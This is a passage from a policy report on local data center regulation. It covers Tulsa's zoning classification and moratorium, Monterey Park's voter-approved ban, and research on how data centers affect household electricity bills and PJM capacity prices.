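Unlike Boone's code, Tulsa's mentioned data centers. On November 6, 2024, the council passed an ordinance that defined them and placed them under "Low-Impact Manufacturing and Industry" (City of Tulsa, 2024). The definition covers computer systems and their cooling, power supplies and on-site electrical equipment, with no upper limit on size. According to the planning office memo *City Council initiation of zoning code amendments regarding data centers* (Miller, 2026), staff chose the category based on what they knew at the time, when the city's data centers were fairly small.

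The code allows these low-impact uses in light industrial districts, some of which are near established neighborhoods. Councilor Lori Decter Wright asked whether the city would have "some kind of say" if a data center company bought land already zoned light industrial, and answered, "I don't think we do." Maranon's *Tulsa leaders consider pause on new data centers as debate grows* reported her remarks in early March.

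In February, planning staff admitted that they had been concerned about noise from the first big data center but "were told there wouldn't be off-site impacts", Orr reported. Councilor Laura Bellis became worried when she learned that "they had asked us to change our noise ordinance", apparently meaning data center developers. The request suggests that the developers may have expected to exceed the existing noise limits.

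At Bellis's request, the council voted unanimously on February 11 to have the planning office study the zoning classification of data centers for 120 days. One option was to move them from the low-impact category to moderate industrial, according to KJRH's *Council directs Tulsa planning office to re-evaluate data center zoning*. The old rules stayed in force during the study, so Bellis also began looking into a moratorium.

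### Anthem and Clydesdale

Project Anthem covers 340 acres in the Fair Oaks industrial park, near 11th Street and the Creek Turnpike. Construction began in early 2026 and should finish in 2028. The campus will have more than 2 million square feet of floor space, according to the Oklahoma Department of Commerce's *Meta Breaks Ground on New $1 Billion Data Center in Tulsa*. That is over four times the size of the building Thor proposed in Urbana.

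The city agreed to exempt the developer from 85% of its property tax for 25 years. The remaining 15% should raise about $36 million, or $1.4 million a year, so the exemption is worth about $204 million. PartnerTulsa, the city's economic development agency, estimated that three years of construction would generate $3.3 billion in economic activity from $800 million in building costs. That is more than four dollars of activity for every dollar spent, which seems high, since much of the equipment in a data center comes from outside the region.

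The Tulsa Flyer (2026) reported that Project Clydesdale is another $1 billion data center, on the outskirts of Owasso, a suburb north of Tulsa. *Data Center planned for north Tulsa County on 500-acre pasture* (Bryan, 2025) probably describes the same project, whose land was rezoned from agricultural to industrial use in June 2025. The developer's representative promised then that the project would not harm the surrounding area. Crews were already building Clydesdale by March 2026, and the moratorium did not affect it.

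Tulsa residents did not know who was developing Anthem when the council voted to exempt it. On April 21, 27 days later, Meta announced at a closed event that it was the developer. About a dozen protesters stood outside, according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026). Mayor Monroe Nichols and Bellis did not attend, as KJRH's *Data center planned for east Tulsa supports Meta* noted. Councilor Christian Bengel, whose district includes the site, attended the event.

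Bengel had signed a non-disclosure agreement with Meta, and protesters accused him of selling them out. He replied that nobody could claim ignorance of the project because it had been "in every media outlet". The media had covered the project widely, but in mid-March the Tulsa Flyer was still reporting that the developer's identity had not been made public.

The delay also kept some of the terms out of the March debate, so the people who spoke before the vote could not question Meta about them. At the announcement, Meta promised to pay the full cost of its electricity and water, match its power use with clean energy and spend $25 million on local infrastructure. It also said there would be about 100 permanent jobs, twice the number that local officials had cited in March.

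### From 365 days to nine months

Bellis's draft ordinance would have stopped the city for 365 days from accepting, processing or issuing building permits for data centers. The City of Tulsa (2026) lists it with an exception, an appeal process and an emergency clause, which lets an ordinance take effect at once. The listing mentions only building permits, so a developer could apparently still ask the city to rezone land during the pause. Oklahoma City's moratorium, by contrast, also halted rezonings.

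Bellis wanted a year so the planning office could finish its recommendations and take them through the required hearings. The Cherokee Nation was also studying the effects of data centers, and Bellis hoped to use its findings. Councilor Phil Lakin suggested 90 days instead, with an extension if the work was not done by a set date. He feared a year-long halt would deter businesses that benefit from hyperscale data centers. "365 seems like a lot," he told Bellis at a committee meeting on the afternoon of the vote, the Tulsa Flyer reported. Others worried about signaling that Tulsa was "closed for business", according to Morgan in *Tulsa City Council votes to approve moratorium on data center construction*.

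Lakin's version would have kept more pressure on the planning office. But a 90-day pause starting March 25 would have ended on June 23, only twelve days after the 120-day study was due. The planning commission and the council would have needed more time than that to consider new rules, so the council would almost certainly have had to extend the pause at least once.

The council settled on an end date of December 31, or earlier if it adopted zoning changes first. It also required a progress report from the planning office about every 60 days. Nineteen people spoke in favor of the moratorium that evening, and every vote cast was for it. Lakin said in The Frontier's *Why Tulsa is hitting pause on data centers* that it passed unanimously because of the compromises. He called it "an important consideration" that projects already in the pipeline could continue.

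### The exemption for Anthem's second phase

The first draft of the ordinance exempted only Anthem's first phase and could have paused the second, according to KJRH's *Tulsa delays Project Anthem rezoning vote amid community concerns*. The council added the second phase to the exemption on the day of the vote.

This was a substantial concession. The second phase would have needed 375 more acres, more than doubling the site, and the city had not yet approved it. Tulsa's land use plan reserved the area for houses, small businesses and parks. The developer wanted the city to redesignate it for employment and then rezone it as industrial.

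City planners recommended that the Tulsa Metropolitan Area Planning Commission refuse both requests, arguing that the change would effectively cut off residential growth in the rest of the district (Orr, 2026, *TMAPC delays decision on controversial 375-acre ‘Project Anthem’ expansion*). Of the 51 emails the planning office received about the proposal, 50 opposed it. At the hearing on March 18, the developer's attorney, Lou Reynolds, asked for two more weeks to respond to the staff report, and the commission agreed. Thirteen residents had signed up to speak, and several had taken time off work to attend, but the commission then let them comment only on the delay.

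A week later the council exempted the second phase, but the developer withdrew the rezoning request before the rescheduled April 1 hearing. The city said the company would keep evaluating its options for the expansion, according to KRMG's *Company behind Project Anthem data center withdraws Phase 2 rezoning request* (2026).

Public Radio Tulsa's *Meta confirms it's behind Project Anthem data center in east Tulsa* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to the moratorium, although the project was exempt. The staff recommendation seems a more likely cause. The moratorium would not have stopped the second phase, but the planning commission was days from a vote that the developer had good reason to expect to lose. The moratorium may still have mattered as a sign that the council's mood was changing, since the council would have had the final say on the rezoning.

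It is unclear whether the exemption would protect a new application. *Oklahoma Moratoria* (2026), the state page of Bommarito's inventory, says it covers "one pending Phase 2 zoning case", but that case is no longer pending. If the ordinance uses similar words, Meta could apply for a new rezoning but might not get building permits until the moratorium ends.

### Underserved districts and a single industry

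Councilor Jackie Dutton voted for the moratorium but told the speakers that she would "support a moratorium indefinitely" if she could. She mainly argued that developers put data centers in the city's more underserved communities. She expected her own district and Vanessa Hall-Harper's, in north Tulsa, to suffer most. She also said the economic data did not show that data centers bring in revenue for the city as a whole, and that nobody knew how they would affect the people living nearby.

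The tax figures for Anthem give her some support. The campus would pay $1.4 million a year, about half of what Thor projected for the city of Urbana alone, although Tulsa is much larger, with around 400,000 people. Lakin pointed out that the city also collects franchise fees on electricity sales, which could be substantial for such a large customer, but the coverage gives no estimate.

The dispute over the second phase is better evidence for Dutton's point about nearby residents. Anthem is in Bengel's district, which isn't one of the two Dutton named, but the city's own planners thought the expansion would leave east Tulsa with less land for housing. The people who live there would bear that loss even if the project covered its costs to the city as a whole.

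Bengel supported both Anthem and the moratorium. In March he called data centers "an animal all its own" that should have their own zoning code, and in April he said he did not want to be "opening the floodgates". By August he was skeptical of the planning office's proposals and said nearly the opposite of what he had said in March, telling the Tulsa Flyer (2026) that the city "can't target a specific industry" and had to be "fair across the board".

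Zoning codes regularly set rules for particular uses, and Tulsa had already singled out data centers in 2024, when the ordinance that classed them as low-impact also added a section about them to the city's parking exemptions and credits. Bengel's objection is stronger as an argument about what kind of rule the city should write. For example, a limit on noise at the property line could apply to factories as well as data centers, and would address the complaint that first caught Bellis's attention.

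Bengel also wanted to see Anthem's effects before the moratorium expired. Because the project was due to be completed in 2028, the city could learn about construction traffic during the moratorium, but not about the noise or water use of a working data center.

### Three sizes of data center

By late August the planning office had produced one report, although the 60-day schedule called for two by then. The Tulsa Flyer obtained it through an open records request. The office suggested dividing data centers into three classes:

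- small, up to 20,000 square feet
- medium, from 20,000 to 100,000 square feet
- large, over 100,000 square feet

Large data centers could go only in industrial zones meant for activities with moderate to substantial harmful effects on their surroundings. Data centers under 5,000 square feet could still open in certain office and commercial areas. The office also suggested raising the 250-foot setback from homes and other protected uses to 1,500 feet.

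Planners like floor area because they can read it off a drawing and an inspector can check it. It's a reasonable guide to how much land a building takes up and how it will look from the street, but a poor guide to power use, which depends on the equipment inside. The Flyer notes that a small data center full of AI servers can use more energy and give off more heat than a warehouse ten times its size.

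Hyperscale buildings draw 200 to 400 watts per square foot by Bommarito's range, but the Saline Township campus in Michigan would need roughly 640. The same floor area in Tulsa could therefore mean very different loads:

| Floor area | Class in Tulsa's draft | At 200 watts per square foot | At 400 watts | At 640 watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 square feet | Largest "small" | 4 MW | 8 MW | 13 MW |
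| 100,000 square feet | Largest "medium" | 20 MW | 40 MW | 64 MW |
| 2 million square feet (Anthem) | Large | 400 MW | 800 MW | 1,280 MW |

At the highest density, a "small" data center in Tulsa would exceed the 10 MW threshold of Baltimore's moratorium. A "medium" one at full load could draw as much power as 54,000 homes. The figures for Anthem are only illustrations, because Meta's announcement doesn't include its power draw. Thor also planned to spend $1 billion, but on less than a quarter of Anthem's floor space, so either Anthem will hold much less equipment per square foot or the two companies counted different costs.

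Power use also affects noise. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the fans and chillers that remove it are a main source of the hum that neighbors complain about. An operator could replace old servers with denser ones, add cooling equipment and make more noise while staying in the same size class.

Other cities have used power as the test, alone or with floor area. Seattle's moratorium covers data centers with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes (close to 20 MW), according to the Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. Oklahoma City amended its moratorium to let data centers of up to 75 MW apply, as the Oklahoma City Free Press' *City Council’s data center exemptions raise questions of favoritism* reported. Tucson, Arizona, proposed to regulate any site that exceeds either 25,000 square feet or 20 MW. According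 to the City of Tucson's *Large Scale Data Centers Code Amendment Fact Sheet* (2026), the proposal counts neighboring buildings under the same controlling owner together, so a developer could not avoid the rules by splitting a campus into smaller buildings. Tulsa could adopt a similar test and keep its size classes. Bellis called the classes a good start but said the city also had to consider water and electricity.

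The setback might limit hyperscale projects more than the size classes would. A 250-foot setback bars data centers from about 4.5 acres around a single house, while a 1,500-foot setback bars them from about 162 acres. On a square 340-acre site with homes along every side, the longer setback would leave about 16 acres in the middle, enough for a one-story building of roughly 720,000 square feet, or about a third of Anthem's planned floor space.

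This would help people who live near a proposed site, including in the districts that Dutton was worried about. But if most of Tulsa's heavier industrial land is in those districts, the zoning change would steer more large data centers there by confining them to that land, and the setback would be the residents' main protection.

Councilor Anthony Archie wanted the city to judge each application individually, as a Cherokee Nation task force had also recommended. Size classes alone would not do this. If the city made large data centers a permitted use in heavier industrial zones, Decter Wright's question from March would still apply, but to different parcels. Archie's approach would require making large data centers a conditional use instead, which gives developers less certainty.

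Neither approach would limit the number of data centers to what the region's power and water supplies can support. Bellis wanted the rules to consider that capacity both inside and outside the city, and told The Frontier that broader state and federal policy was also necessary.

### The extension

The planning office expected to issue further reports in August and October and finish its final recommendations in November. The recommendations would then need to go through the planning commission and the council before the moratorium expired on December 31. In August, Bellis had already mentioned a possible extension.

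By mid-November, nearby Broken Arrow had extended its moratorium by six months (Potter, 2026, *Moratorium banning data center construction in Broken Arrow extended another six months*), and Oklahoma City and Edmond had extended theirs into 2027 (Bennett-Steele, 2026, *Central Oklahoma cities extend pause on data center development*). On December 2, Tomlinson (2026) wrote in *Tulsa data center moratorium likely to be extended through 2027* that Tulsa would probably do the same. Councilors had not yet voted on the extension. They expected to finish the new rules for large data centers by March 31, 2027.

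Taken literally, "through 2027" would move the end date to December 31, 2027, nine months after the target for the rules. The current moratorium ends early if the council adopts zoning changes, so an extension on the same terms could end in the spring. If the council did not vote on an extension in time, the moratorium would lapse at the end of December 2026. Developers could then build data centers of any size on light industrial land again until the new rules took effect.

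The target date is six days after the 365-day moratorium that Bellis first proposed would have ended. Her estimate of how long the work would take was close to right, and the shorter term mainly meant that the council had to take up the question again in December.

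## Monterey Park, California: opposition in a built-up suburb

Monterey Park, a city of about 60,000 people just east of Los Angeles, adopted a moratorium in January 2026 to stop a particular data center proposal, whereas Tulsa's moratorium let that city's largest project go ahead. Within five months, Monterey Park had banned data centers permanently.

### The proposal for Saturn Street

The developer, StratCap, part of the Australian investment company HMC Capital, wanted to replace an empty office building at 1977 Saturn Street, in the Saturn Park business park. A bank had run offices and a data center there until 2016. The city's 2024 environmental study, *1977 Saturn Data Center Draft Initial Study/Mitigated Negative Declaration*, describes a one-story, 218,400-square-foot data center on 15.8 acres that would draw up to 49.9 MW and have 14 emergency diesel generators. The site faces a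 Southern California Edison substation. Bisnow's *Monterey Park Votes To Explore A Permanent Data Center Ban* lists Monterey Park among a handful of Los Angeles-area places with favorable electricity conditions.

At full draw the data center would use as much power as about 42,000 homes, more than twice the number of households in the city. At half that, which is closer to typical use, it would use about as much as all the city's households. Je-Show Yang, who later managed the campaign for the ban, wrote that the data center would use 1.7 times as much electricity as all the city's homes. A Los Angeles Times report, republished as Governing's *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers*, put it at three times the use of the entire city. These figures can't both be right, because a city uses at least as much electricity as its homes do.

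The nearest residential lots are 65 feet west and 165 feet northeast of the site, according to the city's study. News reports give the distance to the nearest home as just under 500 feet, probably measured from the building.

### Notice and organizing

The city had published formal notices and opened the environmental study for comment from October 31 to December 2, 2024. The study concluded that, with some changes, the project would cause no significant environmental harm. In California this finding, called a mitigated negative declaration, lets a city approve a project without a full environmental impact report.

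On October 30, 2025, the city announced a council hearing for November 19. By then the proposed building had grown by 13%, to 247,480 square feet, but the City of Monterey Park's *1977 Saturn Data Center City Council Public Hearing Notice* (2025) mentions no comment period other than the one in 2024.

Few residents seem to have noticed any of this. Steven Kung, who lives about 1,300 feet from the site, learned of the project in December 2025, when his husband showed him a social media post by the activist group SGV Progressive Action. By then the project had been in the city's planning process for about two years, according to LAist's *How Monterey Park residents pushed back on a data center*. Katherine Torres, president of the Monterey Park Women's Club, asked council members why she hadn't known about it, since she had dinner with them and went to their events.

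The council postponed its vote on the project on December 3, and opponents held a teach-in on January 10, People's Tribune reported. A new group, No Data Center Monterey Park, canvassed the city and handed out yard signs. The signs were in English and Chinese and had pictures of dragons, according to *One Big Loser in the California Primary is Already Clear*. More than half of the city's residents are immigrants. Kung said the developer saw "a small city full of Asians and Latinos" and did not expect a fight, though the nearby substation is a simpler explanation for the choice of site.

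The developer agreed in January to prepare a full environmental impact report. By then opponents did not trust the developer to do so without public oversight, they wrote in the Action Network petition *No Data Centers in Monterey Park*. In February the City of Monterey Park (2026) complained that the developer had not told the council or city staff about community meetings it planned to hold in a public park.

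### Jobs, revenue and diesel generators

HMC StratCap promised more than $5 million a year in tax revenue, more than 200 construction jobs and a public park. The revenue would be about $83 a year per resident. According to the city's study, up to 26 people would work in the building over the course of a day. The old office building has 847 parking spaces, which suggests how many people once worked there, but it has stood empty for about a decade.

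Construction workers' unions supported the project. At a hearing in April, union representative Ralph Velador argued that it was unfair to ban data centers before anyone had proposed them, because the city could review each project and refuse the bad ones. Dave Jones, a resident from a union household, replied that other kinds of development would create more jobs, and that those jobs would last longer. Neither offered figures. *MPK City Council Meeting, April 20, 2026* (Monterey Park City Council, 2026) contains a transcript of the hearing.

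The developer said regulators would strictly control the generators. The company would test them one at a time, in the daytime, usually for 15 to 30 minutes a month, but up to 12 could run at once in a power failure. Each would have a 7,000-gallon tank, enough for 24 hours, so 12 could burn 84,000 gallons of diesel in a day. The study did not model how loud they would be in such an outage because the city's code exempts emergency generators from its noise limits. A later version of the plans had 24 generators, according to Yang.

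At the April hearing, a resident who had attended the developer's information meeting compared an outage to living beside several idling diesel trucks for an unknown length of time. She also pointed out that the data center had no confirmed user. The study supports her concern about outages but does not show how often they would happen.

For everyday noise, the study predicted that equipment at the smaller version of the building would produce 56 decibels at night at the homes to the northeast. That equals the existing noise level, which sets the legal limit. Because the two sounds are equal, together they would be 3 decibels louder than either alone, a difference the study describes as barely perceptible in the case of traffic.

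The objections about water were weaker. The design used closed-loop cooling with air-cooled chillers, which would use practically no water, according to the study. The company promised "no pass-through costs" on electricity bills in ABC7's *Monterey Park neighbors push back on proposed data center*. Kung feared that Edison would build a substation and charge its customers for it. According to the study, the developer would own and operate the new substation. That answers Kung's fear but not how such a large customer would affect rates.

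### California's interim zoning law

Section 65858 of California's Government Code lets a city or county halt a land use at once, without the hearings that a zoning change normally requires, while it considers new rules. The halt and each extension need votes from at least four-fifths of the council, or four of Monterey Park's five members. According to the text on FindLaw, the first halt lasts 45 days. After public notice and a hearing, the council can extend it by 10 months and 15 days, and later by one more year. If the council holds a hearing before the first vote, it can instead extend the halt once, by 22 months and 15 days. Either way, the halt can last at most two years.

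The council must also find in writing that there is a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and that approving more permits would result in that threat. Ten days before the halt expires, the council must report on what it has done about the problem.

These findings are the main legal risk. Huntington Park, another small city in Los Angeles County, adopted a moratorium after it received several inquiries about possible charter schools. A state appeals court ruled in 2019 that inquiries alone did not justify it, according to Abbott & Kindermann's *Mere inquiries about potential land uses is insufficient* (2019). A moratorium without the required findings is invalid, according to the California Attorney General's *Urgency Ordinances and Ministerial Approval of Housing Projects* (2023). A California town in Boone's position, where no developer has come forward, would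 therefore have trouble defending a moratorium under this law.

Monterey Park had a pending application, which made it easier to argue that there was an immediate threat. But under rules from 2024, a data center in Saturn Park needed a development agreement adopted by council ordinance. The council could have refused to adopt one, so a challenger might have asked why the city needed an emergency measure. The required finding also concerns the approval of permits, while the moratorium stopped staff from even processing applications.

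An earlier halt in Saturn Park may also have made a new one harder to justify. In June 2024 the council froze new land use approvals there with an urgency ordinance, according to Citizen Portal's *City Council Considers Controversial Moratorium Extension for Saturn Park* (2024), an automated meeting summary. Once such a halt expires, section 65858 allows a new one only in response to different circumstances, so the city would probably have had to show that the data center proposal raised a new problem.

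### From a 45-day halt to a ban

The council planned a ban from the start. City of Monterey Park's *Monterey Park City Council Adopts Data Center Moratorium* (2026), its announcement of the January vote, states that staff would use the 45 days to prepare regulations prohibiting data centers throughout the city. The main votes followed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Days since the first vote | Effect |
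|---|---|---|---|
| January 21 | Council adopts a moratorium for Saturn Park | 0 | 45-day halt, to March 7 |
| February 4 | Council asks for a draft ballot measure | 14 | No change to the halt |
| March 4 | Council extends the moratorium to the whole city and calls the June vote | 42 | First extension, to January 21, 2027 |
| April 20 | Council bans data centers by urgency ordinance | 89 | Immediate ban with no end date |
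| May 6 | Council approves an ordinary ordinance with the same ban | 105 | Second legal basis for the ban |
| June 2 | Voters approve Measure NDC | 132 | Ban that only voters can end |

Hundreds of people came to the January meeting, and nearly 80 residents spoke. Council member Jose Sanchez was already known to oppose data centers, but Mayor Elizabeth Yang's opposition was a surprise. She said her mother and stepfather lived within a mile of the site and that she would not vote for something that would hurt her family. The vote was unanimous.

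Streetsblog LA's *Monterey Park to Draft Ballot Measure Banning Data Centers* (2026) reported that in February the developer's lawyer, James Pugh, threatened to sue and accused the council of giving in to "mob rule". Dozens of people spoke, many from labor unions. The council voted unanimously to have a ballot measure drafted.

On March 4 the council voted unanimously to extend the moratorium, put a ban on the June ballot and have staff draft a separate ban that could take effect before the election. It also unanimously authorized the city attorney, Karl Berger, to take legal action to defend these decisions. Berger called this the "belt, suspenders and girdle approach", according to LAist's *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers*.

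Residents found a gap in the draft ballot measure that evening. City staff said the draft would have banned only projects of one acre or more, CALÒ News reported. The council adopted a version with no minimum size. A lawyer asked for further changes the next day, but the city replied on March 6 that the deadline for the June ballot was that day.

The April ordinances declare data centers a public nuisance and remove them from the zoning rules for Saturn Park and another development area. They apply retroactively to June 21, 2023, about six months before the earliest site drawings listed in the city's study. They permit server rooms that serve only a site's main use, so offices and hospitals can keep their own computers. The council unanimously approved the ordinary version of the ban on May 6, as Monterey Park City Council's *City Council Meeting, May 6, 2026* (2026) records.

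### Measure NDC

Dave Jones said at the April hearing that residents still wanted a public vote because the council had once supported data centers and could do so again. Measure NDC, short for "No Data Center", puts the ban into the part of the city's general plan that only voters can amend.

Resolution No. 2026-R6, a companion to the City of Monterey Park's *Resolution No. 2026-R5* (2026), contains the full text of the measure. Its central sentence is "All data centers are prohibited throughout the City", and under the ballot question the ban would continue "until ended by voters". The measure cited air quality, drinking water, public health and utility rates as reasons for the ban. It needed a simple majority to pass.

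The measure passed with 88.3% of the vote, 10,321 to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The Los Angeles Times described it as apparently the first data center ban that US voters had enacted. Nobody had formally campaigned against it.

The measure defines a data center as a building or "dedicated space within a building" that houses a large group of networked computers, for users on or off the site. Taken literally, that could include a hospital's server room. The April ordinances exempt such rooms, but the measure overrides conflicting local rules, and courts must interpret it broadly. If a court found a conflict, the council could not change the definition without another election.

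### Why the developer withdrew

At the March meeting, Bryan Marsh of HMC StratCap said the company had bought the land in December 2024 after the city gave "assurances about the viability of data center development". He asked the city to work with the company on other uses for the site and said a June election would make that harder. About a month later the company withdrew its application, and Mayor Yang said it would not contest the measure, CBS News reported.

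There is no public record of a lawsuit. Marsh's argument resembled Thor's in Urbana, but HMC StratCap had only an application, which in California does not normally create a vested right. Berger told the council in March that the project did not appear to be vested.

Opponents credited their campaign for the withdrawal. "When neighbors come together, we can win against big corporations," said Roxana Farahani, a co-founder of No Data Center Monterey Park, in Colorado Boulevard's *Data Center Developer Withdraws Monterey Park Proposal* (2026). The campaign had clearly changed the council's position. By April the company faced a moratorium, a planned ban and an election it was likely to lose, and it had little prospect of winning in court.

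The withdrawal would also have made the moratorium harder to extend past January 2027, because the city could no longer cite a pending project as an immediate threat. By then the city did not need an extension, and it had never used the moratorium to write standards under which a data center could open.

### The neighboring cities

Nearby Montebello, El Monte and Baldwin Park also adopted moratoriums. Alhambra banned data centers in a zoning update and then put a ban on its November ballot (Gile, 2026, *Alhambra adds measure seeking to ban data centers to November ballot*).

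The same approach is unlikely to work in the City of Industry, a mostly industrial city nearby with about 300 permanent residents. Residents of the sixteen cities and unincorporated communities that surround it cannot vote in its elections. Industry and three other cities want to attract data centers and other businesses with faster permits and tax incentives. At the April hearing, Samuel Brown, a member of a regional group opposing data centers, said Industry officials often limited public comment to one minute and had removed him from meetings. By October, according to LAist's *San Gabriel Valley residents fighting data centers hit a 12-mile-long snag* (2026), the city had become a difficult opponent for the regional campaign that began in Monterey Park.

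## Electricity bills and grid strain: what the evidence shows

In nearly all of these disputes, opponents said a data center would raise their electric bills. This was the main argument for Baltimore's moratorium, and the developers in Urbana and Monterey Park both promised that their projects would not raise bills. US residential electricity prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a review that Google's charitable arm helped fund. Data centers have clearly raised wholesale power costs on the grid that serves Ohio and Maryland. Studies of earlier years found small effects on household rates, and some found that new data centers lowered those rates.

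### How a data center changes a household's bill

An electric bill covers the electricity itself, the wires that deliver it and, in some regions, a separate payment to keep enough power plants available. A data center can affect all of these.

In regions with a wholesale market, power plants offer electricity at a price, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. The most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for all of them. A data center that runs day and night makes the operator use expensive plants more often, and every buyer then pays the higher price.

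Power plants are also paid for capacity, meaning a promise to be available when demand peaks. The grid operator forecasts the peak, adds a reserve, and buys that amount at auction, normally three years ahead. Everyone pays the same price. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, bought about 134,500 MW in its auction for the year starting June 2027. At that volume, each $10 increase in the price per megawatt-day adds about $490 million to the year's cost.

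New lines and substations are the most visible cost. The developer usually pays for its own connection, but a utility may classify upgrades to the wider grid as a benefit to everyone and charge all its customers for them. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis that found $4.3 billion of such charges for transmission projects that connected data centers in seven PJM states in 2024.

A large new customer can also lower bills. A utility has to pay for its existing lines and plants no matter how much electricity it sells. If it can serve the new customer for less than its average cost, it spreads those fixed costs over more sales, and other customers pay a smaller share.

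### An illustration with round numbers

Suppose a utility has a peak demand of 2,700 MW, half of it from 500,000 households. Its fixed costs are $540 million a year, and it divides them among customers by their share of peak demand, so each household pays $540 a year. A 300 MW data center then opens, and the utility builds lines and plants that cost another $90 million a year to pay off and maintain. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out any change in the market price of energy or capacity.

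| Situation | Fixed costs per household, per year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $540 | |
| All customers share the new cost | $567 | +$27 |
| The data center pays the whole new cost | $540 | none |
| It leaves early and owes nothing | $630 | +$90 |
| It leaves early but still owes 85% of its charges | $553.50 | +$13.50 |
| All customers share, but the new cost is only $30 million | $513 | –$27 |

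When all customers share the cost, the data center pays $63 million of the $90 million that the utility spends on it, and the other customers pay the rest. If the data center leaves, they pay the whole cost. A contract with a minimum payment removes most of that risk, but only until the contract ends. Power plants and lines can last 40 or 50 years, several times as long as many of these contracts.

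The last row uses the same cost-sharing rule as the second, but the utility already has spare capacity and needs to build little, so households save $27 instead of paying $27 more. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about which of these two rows describes the real grid.

### Capacity costs in PJM

The strongest evidence that data centers raise costs comes from PJM, whose territory includes Urbana and Baltimore but not Detroit, Boone, Tulsa or Monterey Park. Its capacity price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $329 for 2026/27 and a record of about $333 for 2027/28. Rivera Rivota and colleagues write that the 2027/28 price would have been nearly $530 without a price cap that Pennsylvania's governor had negotiated.

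Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates what each auction would have cost without data centers. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction, or 38%, to data centers. Over the last four auctions, their share was $29.4 billion, or 46% of all charges.

Much of this money is for data centers that do not exist yet. Utility Dive reported that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in data center costs in the December 2025 auction was for sites that developers had not built but might open in time. Households have to pay even if the developers cancel the projects.

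In the first seven months of 2026, data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale power cost through the capacity market, or 9% of the total, according to Utility Dive (2026). A home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $105 more a year if its utility passed on the full amount. This estimate, from PJM's market monitor, excludes any effect on energy or transmission prices, so the full cost is probably higher.

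But wholesale costs were about $37 per megawatt-hour higher than in the same months of 2025, so the capacity effect explains at most 28% of the increase. Energy prices rose more. They averaged $155 per megawatt-hour in January 2026 and $82 in February, then less than $48 in every month through June, according to Monitoring Analytics. A winter spike therefore explains a good part of the increase residents noticed. Power Magazine noted that the headline auction totals also overstate what customers pay, because some utilities own plants or have private contracts that the auction price does not affect.

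The industry and some analysts also blame PJM. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which the Data Center Coalition paid for, attributes about half of the first big price jump, between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions, to load growth, mostly from data centers. It attributes the rest to changes in market rules, plant retirements and similar causes. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, estimate that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells a rival model of the grid.

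These accounts conflict less than they appear to. When supply is tight, an extra data center, a retired plant and an overcautious assumption all raise the same price, and removing any one of them would lower it. The monitor agrees that data centers did not cause the whole increase, and its estimate can be right even if a better-designed market would have met the same demand at a lower price.

Few new power plants have come, although high prices are meant to attract them. Only about 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity cleared in the July 2026 auction. PJM had already fallen about 210 MW short of its target for 2026/27 and 6,517 MW short for 2027/28. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* puts the reserve for 2027/28 at 14.4% above expected peak demand, below the 20% target, which is meant to keep shortages to about one day in ten years. The report attributes the shortfall to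 the surge in data center load and global supply chain problems. Missing the target leaves less spare capacity when plants fail in extreme weather, though it doesn't make blackouts certain.

PJM expects its peak summer demand to grow from 156,000 MW in 2026 to 183,000 MW by 2030, mostly because of data centers, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. With demand growing this fast, the capacity shortfall is unlikely to close by itself if auctions keep attracting so little new capacity.

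### What happened to household rates before 2025

Studies of actual household rates show milder effects. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory) found that from 2019 to 2024, prices fell after inflation in the states where electricity use grew fastest, and generally rose where use shrank. The American Public Power Association noted that this link was among the most stable results in the study's regressions.

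A correlation like this could mislead, because developers may prefer states where power is already cheap. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), a working paper from the electricity research institute EPRI and the company Watershed, tries to correct for this bias. The researchers used instrumental variables, a method that isolates the data center growth caused by factors unrelated to local prices. They found that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by roughly 4% between 2015 and 2024.

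Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied individual utilities from 2010 to 2024 in *Who Pays for Growth?* and reached the opposite conclusion. When a data center arrived, average rates rose by 2.7% and residential rates by 2.1%. The increase was larger for investor-owned utilities and in states that have opened power generation to competition, and smaller where the data center led to fuller use of the existing grid.

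A Rutgers University group found an increase in household bills of about $1.84 a month after accounting for income, too small to distinguish from chance. There were hints of a larger increase four or five years after a data center opened, but the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) could not find that pattern clearly at the utility level, where regulators set rates.

Several differences help explain why these results conflict:

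- **The years they cover.** The Berkeley, EPRI and Meeks studies all end in 2024. PJM's expensive capacity did not reach customers until June 2025.
- **What they compare.** Meeks and colleagues measured the arrival of a data center, when a utility may have to build a lot at once. The EPRI paper measured further growth across a whole state, which can help pay for what utilities have already built. Both effects could be real.
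- **What they count as harm.** Beer and colleagues found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. But a data center can pay every dollar of its own costs and still raise the market price for everybody else.

Findings for Texas depend heavily on the period studied. Beer and colleagues cite it as a state with some of the fastest load growth and smallest rate increases. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled the effect of opening 371 announced Texas projects, totaling 38,900 MW, by 2030. In a representative case, residential costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $164 a year for a home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase and transmission charges the other 32%.

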